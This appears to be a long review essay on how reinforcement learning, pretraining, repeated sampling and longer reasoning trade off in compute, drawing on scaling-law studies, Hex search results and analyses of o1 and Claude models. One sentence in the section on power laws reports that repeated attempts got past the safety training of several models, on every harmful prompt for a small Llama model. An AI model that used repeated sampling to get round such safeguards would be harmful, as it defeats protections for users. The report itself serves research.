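RL can raise average pass@1 while leaving pass@16 almost flat if it makes some correct answers more likely and others less likely. Suppose a model finds the correct move 4% of the time on each of two puzzles, and RL raises this to 50% on the first and lowers it to 0.4% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 4% to 25%, but average pass@16 rises only from 48% to 53%, because in 16 attempts the model now almost always solves the first puzzle but has only a 6% chance of solving the second.

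Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL merely sharpens the model's existing preferences. Sharpening raises every move's probability to the same power α, greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With α = 2, moves at 60% and 40% go to 69% and 31%. Sharpening can't lift a 4% move above a 60% one, because it widens the gap between them. The rule fitted only moderately well, and the best value of α varied widely between positions, so RL did more than sharpen uniformly. However, repeated sampling could already find a move with a probability of 4%, so promoting that move does not show that RL created an ability from nothing.

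### When reinforcement learning adds new ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that RL does extend what a model can do, contrary to Yue and colleagues. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) write that several earlier studies also found large gains on artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered. They argue that the two sides studied problems of different difficulty.

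To test this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on generated word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining contained. The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Given 128 attempts, the pretrained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. They then ran RL on problems from different ranges, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

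On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it trained on. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, a range the paper calls the model's edge of competence. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in that RL run. This pattern agrees with the arithmetic of useful groups. RL needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and learning from them can help it solve harder ones. Pass@128 was already close to its maximum on the easiest problems, so its lack of improvement there is weaker evidence that RL only makes the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already sample.

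RL also needed a starting point from pretraining. In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue placed the same arithmetic in a new type of story and varied the share of pretraining data made up of two-operation examples of it. When that share was zero or 0.1%, RL did not transfer to the new stories, even though half of the RL problems used them. At 1%, the model generalised to problems with 20 operations. RL compute and pretraining data are complements here, since RL adds little unless pretraining includes enough of these examples. But a law with fixed exponents would not predict such a steep change between 0.1% and 1%.

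The best division of compute also depended on problem difficulty. The study compared RL with mid-training, an intermediate stage in which the model continues next-token training on data closer to the RL tasks. With equal total compute, allocating 20% to RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger RL share worked better on problems with 15 to 20. A single figure for how much mid-training compute a unit of RL compute can replace would therefore be misleading, even for this one model.

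*PRISM* (2026) reports a similar dependence in ordinary language models. Without mid-training, most of the models tested still scored near zero after RL on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points to the average over six benchmarks, and RL then added another 8 to 12. During RL, one family of models gradually learned to solve problems that had seemed unsolvable at the start.

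### Starting reinforcement learning during pretraining

If RL only needs some initial successes, it should work long before pretraining ends. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applying RL to checkpoints saved during the run. After only 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the usual Chinchilla amount, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school maths from about 2% to 18%. If every problem had a 2% success rate, about 28% of groups of 16 samples would contain at least one correct answer, which is enough for learning to begin.

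Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when Bansal and colleagues repeated them with different random seeds. The 18% comes from runs that did improve. The pretraining data also contained an unusually large share of maths, so a model trained on ordinary web text might need more tokens.

RL applied directly to these checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so RL refined those solutions instead of finding others, and they conclude that sharpening comes from the fine-tuning stage. But Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models in their maths experiments and still found a reversal, often at more than 32 attempts. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation,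 and the reversal might have appeared in the earlier checkpoints too with a larger k.

Pretraining data mattered more than model size for the gain from RL. On competition maths, a model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but it did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made that model gain much more from RL. This fits the chess results, where the slope of the RL curve depended more on pretraining tokens than on parameters. However, the tokens added in the maths experiment changed the mix of data as well as the amount.

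Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per problem during RL and found no change in the final result. They trained every run until it stopped improving, so a shortage of useful groups may have slowed some runs without changing their final performance. If so, the expected number of useful groups is a better predictor of how much RL compute a model needs than of the performance it can reach.

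## Trading pretraining compute against inference compute

A weaker model given many attempts can sometimes match a stronger model given one. If the multiplicative law holds, the exchange rate between pretraining and inference compute should be the same at every scale. The clearest test of this prediction comes from a board game.

### Training against search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Each agent has a neural network that learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the agent uses the network to guide its search through a tree of possible continuations. Searching a larger tree takes more compute per move but no further training.

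Jones played the agents against one another to calculate their Elo ratings. Between random and perfect play, an agent with ten times the training compute of another rated about 500 points higher, which gives it odds of about 18 to 1 in a game between them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that when ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, playing strength follows a power law in compute. Strength is defined so that the odds in a game equal the ratio of the two players' strengths, which means that adding Elo points multiplies strength.

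All of these agents used trees of 64 positions, both in training and in play. Jones then tested the 9 × 9 agents with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training compute could make up for a roughly 15-fold cut in search compute. This trade-off followed a straight line on logarithmic axes down to a tree of a single position, which is the constant rate that the multiplicative law predicts. At this rate, ten times the search compute adds about 425 points, and ten times both search and training compute adds 925. The odds of 17.8 to 1 from training and 11.5 to 1 from search multiply to about 205 to 1.

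Jones mentions a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, close to the result in Hex. More compute may therefore help an agent roughly as extra attempts help a language model, by giving it more chances to find a good strategy, but Jones warns that the match could be a coincidence.

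Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. One explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The exchange rate also leaves out how often the agent plays, since training happens once but a larger search tree takes more compute at every move.

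### Where the exchange rate changes

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended this analysis for Epoch AI. They fitted the law

Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of positions in the tree, and σ₁ and σ₂ are S-shaped curves. The two contributions add in Elo points, so training and search don't interact on that scale. But the exchange rate depends on how steep each curve is, so it can still change.

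Weak agents needed slightly more than 40 times the search compute to match the effect of 10 times the training compute, while strong agents needed about 13 times the search compute to match 40 times the training compute. Near perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because larger networks alone could not get within about 500 points of perfect play and only larger search trees could close the gap.

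The upper limit on ratings cannot explain this change, because under the multiplicative law the exchange rate stays constant even when performance has a ceiling. The Hex results therefore support the multiplicative law for weak and mid-strength agents but not for the strongest ones, for which more training no longer makes up for a small search.

### How far the trades go

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how far other techniques let developers trade training compute against inference compute. For each technique, the table shows roughly the widest trade they found before a small further saving in one kind of compute required a very large increase in the other. Pruning means removing the parameters closest to zero and retraining the rest.

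| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more data | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Prune the model | 10 times more | 10 times less |
| Search a larger tree (weak Hex agents) | 10 times less | 40 times more |
| Make many attempts, with costly checking | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Make many attempts, with cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

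The last row is much less certain than the others. It comes from programming problems, where Villalobos and Atkinson extended their curve over twice the range of the data. They expect that additional attempts could eventually stop helping in programming, as happened on an easier maths benchmark.

Some of these savings multiply. In Hex, changing both the tree size and the balance between network size and training data gave a range close to the product of the ranges from changing each alone. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is a special case, because many techniques work in the same way as each other. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both make the model smaller, so a developer who has done one has less to gain from the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expect combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, except where answers are easy to check.

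In 2023, there was too little data to measure the tradeoff between pretraining and inference compute for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Researchers had mostly compared models with and without it, and knew little about how performance changed with the amount of reasoning. RL has since produced models whose reasoning length can vary over a wide range.

### A larger model or more inference?

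*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining compute with inference compute on competition maths problems. It tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra inference compute against a model about 14 times as large that answered each question once. The smaller model used the extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search through possible solutions while a second model graded each step.

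Both options had to cost the same in total. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and both models train on the same number of tokens, the larger model costs M times as much to train and M times as much per answer. With the same total budget, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number of pretraining tokens. For a model 14 times as large, this factor is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79, and 16 when R is 22. The more people use the model, the less extra compute each answer can have.

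Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium questions, extra inference usually beat the larger model, especially when expected use was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model did better. Heavy use also favoured the larger model. They concluded that pretraining and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

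We would expect this dependence on difficulty if both methods need the smaller model to have some chance of success. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, and the estimates took far more attempts per question than the largest inference budget would allow. The comparison also used the correct answers to sort the questions by difficulty.

The experiment cannot show whether the gains multiply, because the larger model never received extra inference compute. Testing for an interaction requires results for both models with and without that extra compute. Snell and colleagues also increased model size without increasing the training data, which is not the best way to use additional pretraining compute.

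### Why repeated sampling can follow a power law

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of attempts over a much wider range. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on maths and programming tests. One small model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the maths problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. In most cases, average pass@k roughly followed the formula

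−ln(pass@k) = a × k^−b

where a and b are positive constants for each model and test. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of problems that remain unsolved, so this share shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts.

This is surprising because the chance of failing a single problem k times is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If p is 1%, the model has a 37% chance of failing all of its first 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of failing all of its first 1,000.

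*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the power law comes from the mix of easy and hard problems. After k attempts, the model has usually solved the problems with a per-attempt success rate well above 1/k, and most of the remaining problems have lower rates. The remaining problems get harder as k grows, so progress on the whole test slows even though the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially.

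Suppose the share of problems with a success rate below x is √x. Then 10% of the problems have a success rate below 1%, and 1% have a success rate below 0.01%. The model leaves 8.8% of the problems unsolved after 100 attempts at each, and 0.89% after 10,000. Making 100 times as many attempts therefore reduces the unsolved share to about a tenth, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5.

More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that average performance follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse also holds. They confirmed this in Brown and colleagues' data on 128 maths problems, where the curve for each problem was exponential and the success rates had the required tail of very hard problems.

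Without this tail, the power law does not hold. In a separate experiment, researchers repeatedly tried to get around the safety training of several models. With one small Llama model, they succeeded on every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and the model's curve fell faster than a power law. The exponent therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and adding a few nearly impossible problems can change it. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) also derives a power law in the number of attempts, using a statistical model based on memorisation.

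### Do better models and more attempts multiply?

Suppose better pretraining multiplies the success rate on every hard problem by the same factor, s. The share of problems left unsolved after k attempts then depends on s × k, so the better model needs 1/s as many attempts to reach the same performance. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for attempts, its curve has the same shape but is shifted to the left.

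Brown and colleagues found roughly this pattern. When they shifted the curves for models in the same family to start at the same pass rate, the curves nearly overlapped. Each model in the family therefore had to increase its attempts by about the same factor to move from one pass rate to another. This is evidence that the gains from pretraining and repeated sampling multiply, in the sense that a better model multiplies the value of every attempt. But it doesn't show how s grows with pretraining compute, which a joint scaling law would need.

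Repeated sampling also cannot help when the success rate is too low. Eight Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, failed every problem on a competitive programming test, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data included too little code.

A larger model also uses more compute per attempt. With equal inference compute, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a higher pass@k than Llama 3 with 70 billion on three of four tests, but the larger model was almost always better on the fourth, competitive programming. These comparisons leave out training compute, and the smaller model needed less of it.

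All these results depend on having a way to recognise correct answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues selected an answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring model, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Without a reliable checker, even a hundredfold increase in inference compute may therefore replace almost no pretraining.

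### A joint law for size, data and attempts

Snell and Brown took the pretrained models as given. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, instead looked for the best way to pretrain a model that will make many attempts at each question. They optimised model size N, training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, under two limits:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

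2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The inference budget is the number of operations per token of the answer, summed over all k attempts, so a smaller model can make more attempts on the same budget. With 2 billion operations per token, a model with 37 million parameters can make 27 attempts, while one with 901 million parameters can make only one.

Roberts and colleagues tried two forms of the joint law. The first adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

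L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −ln(pass@k) over the questions, and G and γ are fitted constants. The law's terms add, so the inputs do not interact on this scale. But their effects on the geometric mean of the success rates multiply, because L is the negative logarithm of that mean. If more data lowers L by 0.2 and more attempts lower it by 0.5, the data raises the geometric mean by a factor of 1.22 and the attempts raise it by a factor of 1.65, for a combined factor of 2.01.

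This agrees with the earlier finding that the two gains almost multiply when success is rare. But the formula cannot hold for unlimited attempts. If a model gives every correct answer a nonzero probability, it will eventually solve every question and L will fall to zero, whereas in the formula L falls only to E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second form predicts accuracy directly. It uses the Chinchilla formula to predict a model's loss on the task, then converts this loss into an average success rate and a measure of how much success rates vary between questions. Roberts and colleagues assume that the success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average pass@k is then

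pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function.

The spread of success rates across questions has a large effect on pass@10. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average chance of success is 10%, but the model has almost no chance on many questions. Pass@10 is then 26%, compared with 65% if the model had a 10% chance on every question.

Pretraining and the number of attempts can interact in this second form. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the share of unsolved questions falls as k^−a when the number of attempts, k, is large. The exponent a depends on model size and training data, so pretraining can change it as well as the starting success rate. A multiplicative law with fixed exponents would not allow this interaction.

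### Why smaller models become optimal

The first form shows why repeated sampling favours overtraining. A larger model must train on fewer tokens to stay within a fixed training budget and make fewer attempts to stay within a fixed inference budget. As N grows, A/N^α therefore falls, but both B/D^β and G/k^γ rise. The Chinchilla rule balances only the first two terms, so including the third always makes the best model smaller. The direction of this shift follows from the formula, but experiments are needed to measure its size and test whether real models behave this way.

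Roberts and colleagues fitted both the loss form and the accuracy form to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, using eight tests of language, knowledge and simple reasoning. Both fits predicted that the optimal models would be much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the shift was larger with the accuracy form. They extrapolated these predictions to 10²⁵ training operations, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiments, so the exact ratios at that scale are very uncertain.

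For a more direct test, they fitted the laws only to 85 checkpoints from an ordinary scaling experiment, then predicted the performance of overtrained models. The average relative error was 2.8% for the loss form and 8.4% for the accuracy form. Both forms somewhat overestimated the overtrained models' performance.

The overtrained models still did best on all eight tests when every model had the same training and inference budgets. The table shows pass@k for five of the tests, with the number of parameters in brackets.

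| Test | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

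The LAMBADA comparison is closest to the usual Chinchilla ratio. The training budget implies that the larger model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on about 3,100. The smaller model was given 27 attempts at each question, compared with about two for the larger model. In the tests with a 901-million-parameter comparison model, that model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, by the same calculation.

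These results are weaker evidence of how useful the models would be. Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which assumes a perfect checker. A program can test code, but a reader who wants the last word of a passage cannot easily pick it out from 27 guesses. The models are also tiny, and some of the scores are close to zero.

### Does the result survive post-training?

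Overtraining could be a mistake if it makes a model harder to improve later, as Springer and colleagues found for some fine-tuned models. Roberts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their checkpoints on three of the tests and refitted the laws. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed far above the Chinchilla ratio.

The best overtrained models also kept their lead after supervised fine-tuning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, fine-tuning raised the score of an overtrained 84-million-parameter model from 1.2% to 66.8%, and that of the best Chinchilla model from 0.22% to 57.6%. The ratio of their odds of answering correctly fell from more than 5 to about 1.5. On the other two tests, the ratio between the scores grew slightly, so fine-tuning did not consistently reduce the advantage.

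They did not test RL. Yue and colleagues found that RL sometimes lowers pass@k when k is large, so a model trained with RL may gain less from repeated sampling. That would weaken the case for training a smaller model in order to sample it more times. But a smaller model also needs less compute for RL rollouts.

### Overtraining when many people use the model

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that overtraining reduces the compute needed for each answer, even without repeated sampling. Roberts and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per parameter, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on about 890 tokens per parameter.

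RL may push this further. Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, suggested in a lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that models may be overtrained by a factor of 100 relative to the Chinchilla optimum because of RL. This is an outside estimate, because the leading developers rarely publish model sizes or the amount of training data.

The number of queries does not appear in the optimisation of Roberts and colleagues, because they set separate budgets for training and for each answer. A developer with one budget for everything has to include it. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the total, ignoring attention, as

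total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × (all tokens generated during the model's lifetime).

They note that earlier studies of this total minimised pretraining loss and did not include the gains from using more inference compute per query.

### The same task with few or many queries

Suppose a developer wants a success rate of at least 55% on a type of programming problem, and a program can check every answer. Each attempt takes 1,000 tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, succeeds 55% of the time on its first attempt. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data, succeeds on only 2% of attempts but reaches a 55% success rate when given 40 attempts per problem.

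The developer could also train the smaller model on ten times as much data. Suppose this raises its success rate to 10% per attempt, so eight attempts are enough. The success rates are invented, but the compute figures come from the formula above.

| Option | Pretraining | Inference per query | Total for 100 million queries | Total for 10 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 40 attempts | 5.9 × 10²² | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
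| 7 billion parameters, ten times the data, 8 attempts | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 attempt | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |

With 100 million queries, the small model with 40 attempts needs about a fifth as much compute as either the large model or the overtrained small model. With 10 billion queries, it needs almost three times as much as the large model. The two need equal compute at about 1.3 billion queries. The overtrained small model needs the least compute with 10 billion queries, because it takes as much compute to train as the large model but less to run. It would lose this advantage if it needed more than ten attempts per query.

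When the number of queries rises 100-fold, the ratio of pretraining compute to inference compute per query rises about 50-fold in the option that uses the least total compute. Under a multiplicative law, if the developer could choose any amount of each, this ratio would rise exactly 100-fold and inference's share of total compute would stay the same. In the example, the share rises from 49% to 66% because the developer has only three options.

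The example also depends on the checker. If the developer had to pick from the 40 answers by majority vote, a correct answer that appears only once or twice would probably lose. The small model would then fall well short of 55%, and pretraining a better model might be the only way to reach the target, even for a small number of queries.

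## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference

Unlike repeated sampling, longer reasoning usually helps only after training has taught the model to use it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how reasoning models owe much of their performance to long responses, which they often learn to write through RL. Part of the benefit of RL therefore appears only when the model generates more tokens at inference.

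Response length can also change during RL. *RM-R1* (2025), which used RL to train models that judge other models' answers, reports runs in which responses grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason. In such runs, more RL also means more inference compute per answer. Developers can reverse this by penalizing length, so that RL teaches the model to reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

### The o1 curves

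When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME. As *Scaling inference* describes them, one plots accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute, both with compute on a logarithmic axis. In both charts, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, so outsiders can't tell how many operations any point represents. The training curve also doesn't show how much inference compute the model used at each point. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, that curve already includes some of the benefit of extra inference compute.

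In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates that each chart covers almost exactly a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% with RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with inference compute.

Two curves are not enough to determine how the gains combine. Suppose the last point on the training curve belongs to the same model as the inference curve, and reasoning length stayed fixed during training. We then know the fully trained model's score at every length, but we know the early model's score (33%) only at the length where the fully trained model scores 66%. The table shows what the early model would score at the shortest and longest lengths under three rules.

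| Rule | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points add | −13% (impossible) | 47% |
| Success rates multiply | 10% | 40% |
| Odds multiply | 6% | 50% |

If the early model had not yet learned to use longer reasoning, it would stay near 33% even at the longest length. OpenAI could distinguish that case from the others by running one early checkpoint with the most inference compute.

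### How slowly RL compute pays

On the o1 charts, a tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 points, and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 16.5, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. From this, Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. The RL figure is rounded, and a gain of exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase would put it at about 4,300 times.

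Ord checked the slope against a chart from the launch of o3. The chart covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3. Accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over that range, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. He also compared finished models. Trained with about a tenth of o3's RL compute, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the two slopes predict. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord has no published figure for that.

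Better pretraining could explain part of the difference between these models. OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of its base models, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If that is right, pretraining explains little of the difference, though other changes in post-training might explain more. But Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

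Ord also estimates how much RL compute it would take to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. He takes this as equivalent to 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he arrives at 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

The estimate is sensitive to the first exchange rate. In Jones's Hex results, a tenfold change in training compute trades for a 15-fold change in search. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would be equivalent to 225 times the inference compute and about 50,000 times the RL compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times the inference compute to compensate, which would raise the RL multiple to about 400,000. Combining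 exchange rates in this way also assumes that they stay constant across tasks and amounts of compute, as the multiplicative law requires.

Epoch AI considers the data too limited for strong conclusions. The o1 charts have few points and unlabelled axes, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at first, because it was a small part of the total training cost.

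That low starting point made early RL scaling worthwhile despite the shallow slope. In Ord's illustration, increasing RL tenfold from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. When RL already equals pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point and that other leading developers were close to it. He concluded that the period when RL could be scaled with little added compute was nearly over, and that inference was the main remaining way to use more compute. But he assumed that pretraining had stalled, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss began improving again with GPT-5.3.

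### Dividing the gain between RL and inference

The slopes describe the effect of adding more RL to a model that already reasons. In an earlier essay, also from October 2025, Ord examined the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. He used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

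Ord plotted the scores against the number of tokens in the models' answers and drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's results at different lengths. The older model fell slightly below the line. He calls this vertical gap the RL boost, meaning the gain from RL at the same answer length. The remaining gain comes from longer answers, and he attributes it to inference.

| Benchmark | RL boost | Gain from longer reasoning | Share attributed to inference |
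|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning model's answers were up to 30 times as long as the older model's. On GPQA Diamond, most of the gain required more than ten times the inference compute.

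Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. They measured the effect of RL by turning off Sonnet 3.7's thinking mode, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. On Ord's trend line for MATH level 5, doubling the length adds about 6 points, as much as the whole RL boost, so correcting for length makes a large difference.

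Ord finds that the RL boost is still much smaller than the gain from longer reasoning when he replaces the straight trend line with an S-shaped curve. His assumption about the older model could be wrong. If Anthropic improved the base model before applying RL, the gap includes that improvement, and the true RL boost is even smaller.

### The missing measurement

Ord's calculation uses results for the base model with short answers and the reasoning model with both short and long answers. It has no result for the base model with 30 times as many tokens, so it can't show how much of the 28 points depends on RL.

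Suppose the base model would gain nothing from longer reasoning. RL alone then adds 6 points, and RL and longer reasoning together add 34, so 28 points come from their interaction. If we count RL first, as Ord does, we attribute 6 points to RL and 28 to longer reasoning. If we count longer reasoning first, we attribute all 34 to RL. The Shapley value from game theory averages the two orders, which gives 20 points to RL and 14 to longer reasoning.

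The table repeats the calculation for other possible results. Each split gives RL's points first.

| Base model's gain from 30 times the tokens | Interaction | RL counted first | Inference counted first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 28 | 6 and 28 | 34 and 0 | 20 and 14 |
| 6 points | 22 | 6 and 28 | 28 and 6 | 17 and 17 |
| 14 points | 14 | 6 and 28 | 20 and 14 | 13 and 21 |
| 28 points | 0 | 6 and 28 | 6 and 28 | 6 and 28 |

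The order matters unless the base model would gain the full 28 points from longer reasoning. Averaging the two orders gives inference more than half of the credit whenever the base model gains more from longer reasoning than from RL at a fixed length. That threshold is 6 points on MATH level 5, 9 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on OTIS Mock AIME.

By Ord's split, limiting the reasoning model to short answers loses 28 of the 34 points. Removing RL but keeping the large token budget could lose anywhere from 6 to 34 points, or more if the base model performs worse when it gives long answers.

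A gain of exactly zero would also rule out the multiplicative law, because no change of scale could remove the interaction.

### Experiments that come close

To test this directly, researchers would need to give models with different amounts of RL the same range of reasoning lengths. *RM-R1* raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens in training and at inference together, and found that performance clearly improved. This makes sense for comparing complete systems, but it can't show how a model trained with a 512-token limit would perform with 8,192 tokens at inference.

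Yue and colleagues gave models the same inference compute before and after RL, in the form of repeated attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the base models eventually overtook the RL versions. Extra attempts therefore helped less after RL, whereas Ord's account suggests that RL makes longer reasoning more valuable. But their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the base model did not have to identify its correct answer. The result of the missing measurement therefore depends on how the base model uses its 30-fold budget and on whether something can check its answers.

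*e3* (2025) notes that developers can also fine-tune a base model on long reasoning written by humans or stronger models. Such a model could use the extra tokens without any RL of its own, so some of the 28 points may depend on training with long reasoning in general rather than on RL specifically.

There is a little more evidence for models that already reason. Ord expects additional RL to move the inference trend line up or to the left, and perhaps change its slope. He notes that the slope usually seems to stay the same on the leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. If ten times the RL compute always moves the line left by a factor of about three, the gains multiply in effective inference compute, so ten times the RL compute and ten times the tokens together have about the same effect as 30 times the tokens. However, the models on the leaderboard also differ in other ways, and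 Ord warns that comparing released models can make the RL boost look larger than it is.

### Does the cost of long reasoning last?

A developer pays for RL once, but reasoning that is 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive. Ord therefore sees dependence on inference as a lasting burden. In a comment on Ord's essay, a reader named Peter replied that developers can turn inference output into training data. In this form of distillation, the model reasons at length, a checker keeps the good answers, and training then teaches a model to produce similar answers more cheaply.

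This can take much less compute than serving users. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section, 16 long attempts at each of a million problems would take about 2.2 × 10²² operations, or 4% of pretraining compute. A billion long answers to users would take more than 60 times as much. If distillation works, a gain that first required long reasoning will later appear with shorter reasoning, and would then count as a gain from training under Ord's method.

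Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL improves performance largely through longer outputs, but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

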